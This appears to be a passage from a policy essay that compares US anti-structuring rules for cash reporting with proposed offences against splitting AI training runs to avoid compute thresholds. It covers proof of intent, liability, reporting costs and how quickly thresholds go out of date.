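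California's ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how a developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its safety framework. A false figure for training compute does not clearly fall under any of these, although the developer would still violate the law by failing to publish the documents required for the hidden model.

The fines in these three laws don't target contractors, resellers or cloud employees who knowingly help to hide the total. US export controls are broader. The Export Administration Regulations (15 CFR § 764.2) prohibit anyone from taking any action, including a transaction, with intent to evade the rules. The section also covers attempts, false statements and aiding a violation. If a chip seller split one large order among shell companies to avoid needing a licence, prosecutors could rely on the evasion clause even if each order looked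 lawful by itself.

The clause has not stopped companies from designing products to fit the limits, as Nvidia did with the A800. That chip was actually below the limit, while the divided order would only appear to be, and a compute offence would need to make the same distinction.

### When the total already decides the matter

Four cases under the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP show what an offence copied from section 5324 would add to a rule that counts all the compute used to produce a model's weights.

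| Case | Rule on the model's total | Offence copied from the cash law |
|---|---|---|
| A developer chooses to train with 9 × 10^24 FLOP so that it will not have to notify | No breach | Possibly an offence, because any amount is enough if the purpose is evasion |
| A developer uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP at three cloud companies and notifies the Commission | No breach | No offence |
| A developer does the same but hides two of the jobs and does not notify | Breach | Offence |
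| Two companies agree that one will train a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other will add 2.5 × 10^24, so that neither has to notify | Probably no breach, unless the second company acts on the first one's behalf | Offence |

In the first case, the copied offence would punish a developer for building a smaller model, which is one of the results the threshold is meant to encourage. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the offence to models whose real or planned total exceeds the threshold. In the third case, the developer has already broken the law, so the offence would add only a heavier penalty and perhaps personal liability.

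The reason is that compute laws place the duty on a different party. Anzalone could split his purchases without breaking the reporting rules because only the bank had a duty to report, and on most days the split kept that duty from arising. A developer has its own duty, which depends on a total that stays the same even if it divides the work among several accounts. In Aldrich's terms, a developer that divides a run for a model above the threshold either complies openly or conceals an existing duty.

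The fourth case is the only one in which the copied offence clearly covers conduct that the counting rule misses. Making whichever company takes a model past the threshold responsible for the total would also close that gap, without requiring regulators to prove an agreement.

The better argument for an offence is that lawmakers cannot foresee every gap. Pistillo and Villalobos cite the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warns that a compute threshold encourages developers to keep models below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. A ban on evasion would at least discourage schemes that the drafters of the counting rule did not anticipate.

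A purpose test would work poorly, however, for the techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos examine. They note that most frontier models are fine-tuned in some form, to suit particular uses or to align with human preferences. A developer may also distil a model because a smaller one is cheaper to run. When one decision both saves money and keeps the total below the threshold, a court would have to decide how much each motive mattered. The statute would have to specify whether evasion must be the main purpose or only one of several.

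The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 already uses an alternative that depends less on punishment. It places extra duties on the largest online platforms, partly based on turnover and number of users. Article 13 prohibits a company from splitting its services to avoid those thresholds, and lets the Commission apply the duties even if the company does so. The second part matters more, because a company gains nothing from a split that the regulator can disregard. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models contains no such clause, although the Commission's power to designate a model below the compute threshold could serve a similar purpose.

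### If cloud companies have to report

The case for an offence becomes much stronger if lawmakers give cloud companies a reporting duty like a bank's. Suppose each cloud company must report any customer who uses more than 5 × 10^25 operations for training. A developer trains a model using 4 × 10^25 operations at each of three companies, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. The model is above the American threshold, so the developer still has its own duties, but none of the companies has to report the developer. If the developer reports nothing either, the regulator has no independent record of the training.

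This recreates the problem Congress faced before 1986. The developer has not made any cloud company break a rule, so a law against causing a missed report would not apply. Only an equivalent of section 5324's third prohibition, which bans splitting itself, would cover the conduct. The harm would also be the same, because the regulator would lose information the law was meant to supply.

A compute statute could make a timely and accurate declaration a complete defence to structuring. A developer with good reasons to use three cloud companies could tell the regulator about all three and declare the combined total, and it would then have hidden nothing. Courts would have to examine motives only when a developer both divided the work and left the regulator uninformed. Cash law gives a shopkeeper who deposits $9,500 twice a week no such simple way to show that she is not hiding anything, and Congress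 could hardly ask every small depositor to file a declaration.

A structuring offence could also cover people who help. In Ratzlaf's case, prosecutors charged his wife and the casino employee who took him to the banks. A compute version could cover a reseller that lends its name to an account, or a cloud salesperson who suggests dividing an order to avoid a report. Making the developer liable for its total compute does not deter these people. The developer may need their help, because few companies can supply enough chips and each new account must be in someone's name.

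### Telling purpose from routine

Proving purpose would be harder for compute than it was for Hastert's cash, because most large training runs look divided. Equipment failures alone can split a run into hundreds of pieces. In its 2024 account of training Llama 3 405B, Meta reported 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. After an interruption, a developer restarts from a saved copy of the weights. A developer may also train in stages to test the model before choosing the next data, or use several cloud companies because no single one has enough free chips. Any of these can leave the same broad pattern as a split meant to avoid a report.

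A depositor's questions about the reporting limit can raise suspicion, but a developer's emails about whether a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP are part of normal compliance, because the EU requires developers to estimate their total training compute before a large run. To prove intent, an investigator would need evidence of what the staff decided to do with that estimate.

Some records would still distinguish well between the explanations. When hardware fails, the machines record an error, the job stops at an irregular point, and the developer usually restarts it soon in the same account. If several jobs stop just below a reporting limit, with no errors, and continue under other customers' names, equipment failure does not explain the pattern. But the developer might have bought fixed blocks of computing time that happened to end there, so the investigator should compare the jobs with the contracts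 and with the developer's earlier runs.

Hastert's case suggests looking for a change in behaviour after a warning. If a customer has used one account for a year and opens two more through other companies soon after its supplier asks about its total compute use, the timing needs an explanation. A new contract or a shortage of chips could explain it, and the supplier's records would show whether chips were available.

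Differences between a company's internal and external descriptions of the work would be even stronger evidence. Engineers need to know which weights each job started from, so their logs will normally record the divided work as one run. The company would have no obvious technical reason to tell its cloud suppliers that the same jobs are unrelated projects for different clients. Similarly, in *Tobon-Builes*, there might have been an innocent reason for splitting the purchases, but buying checks in invented names is much harder to explain.

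Courts can accept this kind of inference. Even when the U.S. Supreme Court required proof that Ratzlaf knew the law, it noted that a jury could infer knowledge from a defendant's conduct. Knowledge would be fairly easy to prove against frontier developers, since companies with legal departments and published safety frameworks cannot plausibly claim that they had never heard of the threshold. It would be harder to prove why they arranged the jobs as they did.

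### Liability for the total, with or without intent

Under strict liability, a regulator has to prove only that the model exceeded the threshold and that the developer did not perform the resulting duties. It still has to establish which jobs trained the model, but it does not have to prove motive. The EU's rule for fines comes close to this, although the Commission must show at least negligence. A frontier developer that lost track of a training job large enough to matter would struggle to show that it took reasonable care.

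Strict liability is appropriate for a developer because it controls the records and can count its own compute more easily than anyone else. It can also avoid a violation by notifying early when its estimate is close to the threshold. This burden is small compared with the one strict liability would put on a depositor, who would need to understand the business-day rule and each bank's duties to know when he was at risk.

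Such a rule would be harsh, however, if it ignored honest measurement errors. The European Commission accepts a 30% margin of error, so a developer slightly over the threshold may report a figure below it in good faith. A fair rule would let the developer correct the figure without a penalty, and would impose a fine only if the developer delayed after discovering the error. A company that continues training another developer's model may also not know how much compute went into the original weights. It should have to ask for the figure and make a reasonable estimate if nobody provides one, but it should not be liable for a number that the first developer falsified.

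A purpose offence has one practical advantage when a developer has destroyed its job records. A regulator may then be unable to prove that the total exceeded the threshold, but messages about dividing a planned run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP among false accounts could still prove an attempt. However, lawmakers can deal with most such cases by requiring developers to keep job records for several years and by punishing the destruction or falsification of those records, which is easier to prove than the reason for a split.

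Liability for people outside the developer should still require intent. A cloud company that rents 20,000 chips to a customer usually cannot tell whether the jobs continue a model trained elsewhere, so strict liability would punish it for facts it could not discover. It should be liable if it knowingly helps to hide a model's total training compute or files a false report. The heaviest penalties should also depend on intent. If lawmakers require cloud companies to report, they could add a narrow offence for anyone who divides work or falsifies an account to prevent that report, with disclosure as a defence. Until then, counting all of a model's training compute and setting fines large enough to matter to a frontier developer would do more to prevent splitting than a general crime of compute structuring.

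## What anti-structuring rules cost, and whom they hit

US institutions filed 21.5 million CTRs and 4.8 million SARs in fiscal year 2025, according to FinCEN. Most CTRs describe lawful business, but banks still pay to file them and customers give up some privacy. Some customers lost far more, because for several years the IRS seized money from their accounts mainly on the evidence of how they had deposited or withdrawn it.

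### How many reports anyone opens

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) covers the 167 million CTRs that institutions filed from fiscal year 2014 to 2023. By the end of that period, law enforcement agencies had opened about 9 million of them, or 5.4%, through FinCEN's search portal. The share was only 7.6% even for reports from 2014, which had had the most time to turn up in a search.

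Several agencies also copy the reports into their own systems, which the portal does not track. GAO could combine both sources only for 2023, when agencies opened less than 3% of the decade's CTRs. These counts are rough because an investigator can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any, or learn what they need from a list of search results without opening a report.

FinCEN estimated in 2020 that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file, which GAO converts to roughly $3.40. Three of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed found this reasonable, while others put the cost at $10 to $81. For 21.5 million reports, the total is $73 million a year at the official figure and $215 million to $1.7 billion at the higher ones. Banks that want fewer reports have a reason to give high estimates, but they also said that FinCEN had left out reviews by managers and compliance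 staff. One bank said a branch manager's review alone can take 45 minutes.

Banks may exempt some business customers from CTRs, but larger banks told GAO they rarely do, because an exemption takes more work and carries more risk than filing. Many customers of smaller banks don't qualify. As a result, food shops, restaurants and gas stations account for the most CTRs among the industries banks name on the form, although investigators opened fewer than 2% of those reports in 2023.

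Aggregation also affects people who never reach the threshold. When a courier brings in $4,000 in the morning, the bank cannot know whether he will return with $7,000 in the afternoon. Some banks therefore record the identity of anyone who handles $500 or more in cash for a customer, and some do so for every transaction. Some customers cancel or split a deposit when the teller asks for their details, and the bank may then have to name them in a suspicious activity report, even if they only wanted privacy.

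A cloud company that had to add small jobs together would have the same problem. It would need to identify customers who rent only a few chips, in case their jobs later turned out to be part of a large run. Counting only jobs above a minimum size would exempt nearly all of these customers. Some ordinary customers would still be covered, and a needless report about one of them could reveal its plans.

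### What investigators do with the rest

Law enforcement agencies reply that a report can be valuable years after a bank files it, because they mostly search the database for people they already suspect. FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of its reports in fiscal 2025. Nobody can tell in advance which restaurant owner will become a suspect, so a low share of reports being opened does not by itself prove that filing the rest was wasteful.

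GAO surveyed all 327 agencies with direct access to the reports, and 60% replied. It estimates that 96% of the agencies had used CTRs in the preceding three years and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. Two-thirds of the investigations that the IRS's criminal branch opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with at least one CTR, but only about 1% began from a CTR. The FBI could link 48% of the active investigations in its organised crime and drug programme to a CTR or SAR.

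Such links do not show that the reports helped, because someone who runs a cash business will usually have CTRs on file whether or not an investigator needs them. FinCEN also reports that 91% of surveyed users found the data valuable, but warns that low response rates may limit what we can learn from the survey.

More usefully, GAO asked what the agencies would have done without CTRs. An estimated 90% could have used SARs about matters other than structuring, and 64% could have done so with similar efficiency. This suggests that many CTRs duplicate other information in the file. But abolishing them could still hurt investigations, because the CTR also changes how criminals behave. Officials told GAO that people who try to avoid the report act in ways that are easier to notice, and from 2019 to 2022 agencies opened SARs about structuring more than 450,000 times a year. A threshold can therefore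 produce evidence even if nobody reads the reports it requires, but some of this evidence concerns people whose only offence was avoiding the report.

Records of large computing jobs could be useful in the same way, for instance when a regulator discovers an undeclared model two years after its training.

### Crying wolf

The government fines a bank for failing to report a launderer, but not for reporting an honest customer. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how this affects the reports that depend on a bank's judgement, such as SARs.

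In the model, a bank examines one transfer, which is either lawful or money laundering, and receives a signal that is correct with probability δ. The bank then decides whether to report. The government sees whether the bank reported, but not the signal, and chooses how hard to investigate. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank.

Let α be the share of transfers that are laundering. The probability of laundering is then β₁ after a suspicious signal and β₀ after a reassuring one:

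β₁ = αδ / (αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ))

β₀ = α(1 − δ) / (α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ)

Suppose that 1 transfer in 100 is laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. Then the probability of laundering is 8.3% after a suspicious signal (β₁) and 0.11% after a clean one (β₀). Because even β₀ is above zero, a bank that doesn't report a transfer always risks a fine. If the government uncovers 5% of the laundering that banks don't report, the expected fine for not reporting is the probability of laundering × 0.05 × the fine. The bank reports whenever this exceeds the cost of a report, here $50.

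| Fine for a missed case | Expected fine after a suspicious signal | Expected fine after a reassuring signal | What the bank reports | Share of reports that concern laundering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2,083 | $28 | Suspicious transfers | 8.3% |
| $5 million | $20,833 | $280 | All transfers | 1% |
| $5 million, plus a fee of $300 per report | $20,833 | $280 | Suspicious transfers | 8.3% |

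The example uses invented amounts and holds the government's effort constant, whereas in the full model that effort responds to the reports. It still shows the mechanism, in which the higher fine leads the bank to report every transfer, so the government learns no more than if the bank had reported none.

The last row shows one remedy Takáts proposes, a fee on reports. The fee makes needless reports costly for a bank, which otherwise ignores the fact that each extra report makes the others less informative. The simpler remedy is a lower fine for failing to report. He also concludes that this fine should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate more, so a bank that stays silent already runs a greater risk of being caught.

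As evidence, Takáts points out that US fines and reports increased after the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, while money laundering prosecutions fell and estimates of its volume stayed stable. The model predicts this pattern, but prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. The fines he cites ranged from $24 million to $50 million, but fines have since become much larger. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on only three businesses or groups.

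Italian data suggest that pressure on banks does not always lower the quality of their reports. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks' reporting before and after on-site inspections. Banks filed more reports as a result of inspections, especially when the authority followed up with action, and the increase was not confined to low-quality reports. An inspection puts less pressure on a bank than a huge fine does, and it can reveal that the bank has been reporting too little, so the finding and the model can both be right.

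Dilution also does less harm when investigators search for a name they already have, because ten thousand needless SARs about other people hardly get in the way. They hinder an analyst much more when she has to decide which of this week's reports deserve a new investigation.

In October 2025 FinCEN and the federal bank supervisors issued guidance meant to discourage defensive filing. They confirmed that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a SAR, and said that banks need not document a decision not to file. Not filing therefore takes less work, but banks still face the same risk of a fine if they miss a case.

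Cloud companies would probably over-report too if lawmakers fined them heavily for missing a hidden training run but did not penalize needless alerts. A moderate fine would work better for them. Takáts recommends lower fines for banks because they are informants, not criminals, so the argument does not extend to developers who hide their own compute totals.

### Seizures of lawful money

Under US law, the government can take money involved in structuring without charging its owner with a crime, a procedure called civil forfeiture. Agents need a warrant based on probable cause to seize the money. If the owner contests the case, the government can keep the money only by showing that a violation more likely than not took place.

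In 2012 the IRS seized $446,000 from the brothers Jeffrey, Richard and Mitch Hirsch, who owned a distribution company and had made many deposits of less than $10,000. According to *Trump Signs Law Making It Harder for IRS to Seize Money* (Lucas, 2019), the government never charged them or gave them a hearing, and it returned the money after the case attracted national press coverage.

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), who audits the IRS, later examined how common such cases were. For TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), auditors drew a random sample of 306 investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets mainly for structuring. They could classify the money in 278 of them:

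- In 26 cases, the money came from a crime or the owner used it for one.
- In 252 cases, or 91%, the money had a lawful source. The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of these.
- In the remaining 231 cases, the auditors found no offence besides the alleged structuring. The government kept $17.1 million from these owners.

Businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations, made up 210 of the 252 lawful cases.

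Many of the owners had probably broken the law as Congress wrote it. The auditors obtained records of 229 interviews, and in 141 of them the owner knew that cash transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted keeping transactions below that amount. The IRS manual describes forfeiture as a way to disrupt criminal enterprises, but agents were mostly enforcing a reporting law against people who appeared to have no other crime to hide.

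The procedure made mistakes hard to correct. Agents conducted 92% of the interviews after the seizure, so judges usually approved warrants based on a list of transactions, without the owner's explanation. In 29% of the files with usable documents, that list included transactions above $10,000, which is odd for someone trying to avoid reports. In 54 cases, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance limit on cash, but TIGTA found no evidence in 43 of them that agents had considered it.

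TIGTA is sometimes too generous to the owners. The explanations it counts as reasonable include wanting to avoid the "hassle" of filling out forms, though saying so comes close to admitting the offence.

Agencies that helped with an investigation also stood to gain, since they could receive up to 80% of the proceeds. The Treasury gained $57.5 million from civil structuring seizures between fiscal 2012 and 2015, and other agencies received $25.3 million of it. Some prosecutors encouraged "quick hit" seizures followed by a negotiated settlement. Only one of the 252 owners with lawful money took her case to judgment, and she won because the government had missed a deadline.

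On 17 October 2014 the IRS announced internally that it would no longer pursue money from lawful sources for structuring alone, unless the circumstances were exceptional. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures, which had already been declining, fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. The Department of Justice adopted a similar policy in March 2015. The IRS later sent about 1,861 letters telling owners how to ask for their money back and, by the time of the audit report, had received 454 petitions.

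Congress turned the policy into law with the Taxpayer First Act of 1 July 2019. As Reason's *New Law Stops IRS From Stealing People's Money* explains, the IRS may now seize property for structuring only if it came from an illegal source or if the owner structured it to conceal another violation. The IRS must also notify the owner within 30 days, and the owner can have a hearing on whether there was probable cause. The restriction, now in the U.S. Code's *sec 5317*, did not change the offence, so prosecutors can still charge someone who structures lawful money, as they charged Dennis Hastert.

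The closest equivalent to seizure for compute would be suspending a developer's cloud account because its jobs looked like parts of one run. A firm that had divided the work because chips were scarce might lose weeks of training before it could explain. The IRS seized money before asking questions so that owners could not move it. But a developer cannot undo past computing, and the cloud company already has the usage records, so a regulator can usually ask for an explanation before suspending the account.

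### The $10,000 line after half a century

The Treasury set the $10,000 CTR threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculates that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023. Partly because inflation has brought smaller transactions under the rule, annual CTRs rose from 12.9 million in fiscal 2002 to 20.9 million in fiscal 2023. An inflation-adjusted threshold would have reduced filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014. Even a $20,000 threshold would have reduced them by 65% in 2023.

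Most investigators oppose raising the reporting threshold, and an estimated 76% of the agencies in GAO's survey expected an increase to harm their work. According to the IRS, the median CTRs in its criminal investigations were for $12,000 to $12,543. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that nearly half of the investigations opened in fiscal 2025 had a main subject with a CTR below $20,000.

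These figures show that investigators use small reports, but not that small reports are especially useful. About two-thirds of all CTRs are for $20,000 or less, so the median of a random sample would also be below $20,000. GAO found that agencies opened 3.4% of reports above $50,000 in 2023, compared with 2.2% of smaller ones. Raising the threshold moderately would probably lose some useful records, along with far more that nobody opens.

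In March 2025 FinCEN ordered money transmitters, check cashers and similar businesses in parts of California and Texas near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It later raised this threshold to $1,000, and renewed the order at that level in September 2026. A lower threshold takes more work to stay under. Someone with $9,000 needs at least 45 transactions to keep each at $200 or below, but only nine to keep each at $1,000 or below. But the businesses also have to report cash transfers to relatives abroad, of a few hundred dollars under the first threshold or somewhat more than $1,000 under the second.

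A compute regulator could likewise set a temporary lower threshold for one region or type of customer. The lower threshold would catch smaller pieces of a divided training run, but it would also cover many universities and small companies.

Banks want a higher general threshold. A bill that Representative Barry Loudermilk introduced in March 2025 would raise the reporting thresholds and adjust them for inflation every five years, according to a summary on congress.wiki. America's Credit Unions' *Streamlining CTR, SAR reporting would ease burdens, aid law enforcement* supports the bill's figure of $30,000 for CTRs. The American Bankers Association wants a threshold at least that high and simpler aggregation rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed higher thresholds in September 2026. Congress had asked the Treasury to review the CTR threshold by January 2022, but GAO found the review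 still unfinished in mid-2024.

### Why a compute threshold ages faster

Inflation pushes more deposits over the fixed $10,000 threshold, and a regulator can correct for this with a price index. A fixed compute threshold becomes outdated in two opposite ways. More models cross it as developers spend more on training, but as algorithms improve, models that the law was meant to cover can fall below it.

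At the threefold yearly saving that Seferis and Fist cite, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take the following amounts later:

| Years from now | Operations needed | Above the American threshold? | Above the European threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | No | Yes, barely |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | No | No |

Inflation cut the real value of $10,000 by a factor of 7.3 over 51 years. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, it would change what a fixed compute threshold represents by as much in less than two years. The rate is uncertain and may differ between kinds of capability, but even if each threefold reduction took two years, the same change would take less than four.

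Growing budgets do not cancel out this effect, because the two trends concern different models. Larger budgets push developers over the threshold who are well behind the frontier and whose models may no longer be unusual. Better algorithms let other models fall below it that may be as capable as those that first worried lawmakers. A regulator that raises the threshold to spare the first group also exempts more of the second, while lowering it adds paperwork for the first. No single index can resolve this tradeoff, so whoever adjusts the threshold also has to look at what models near it can do.

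The five-year interval in Loudermilk's bill would be far too long for compute. After five years at the same rate, a capability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 4 × 10^23, or 1/243 as many. A yearly review would be more realistic, but it would need better evidence than FinCEN has used for cash. GAO criticised FinCEN for collecting data on which CTRs investigators open but not using that data to judge the reporting rules. A compute regulator could record from the beginning which notifications led it to examine a model more closely, and which models below the threshold it examined anyway.
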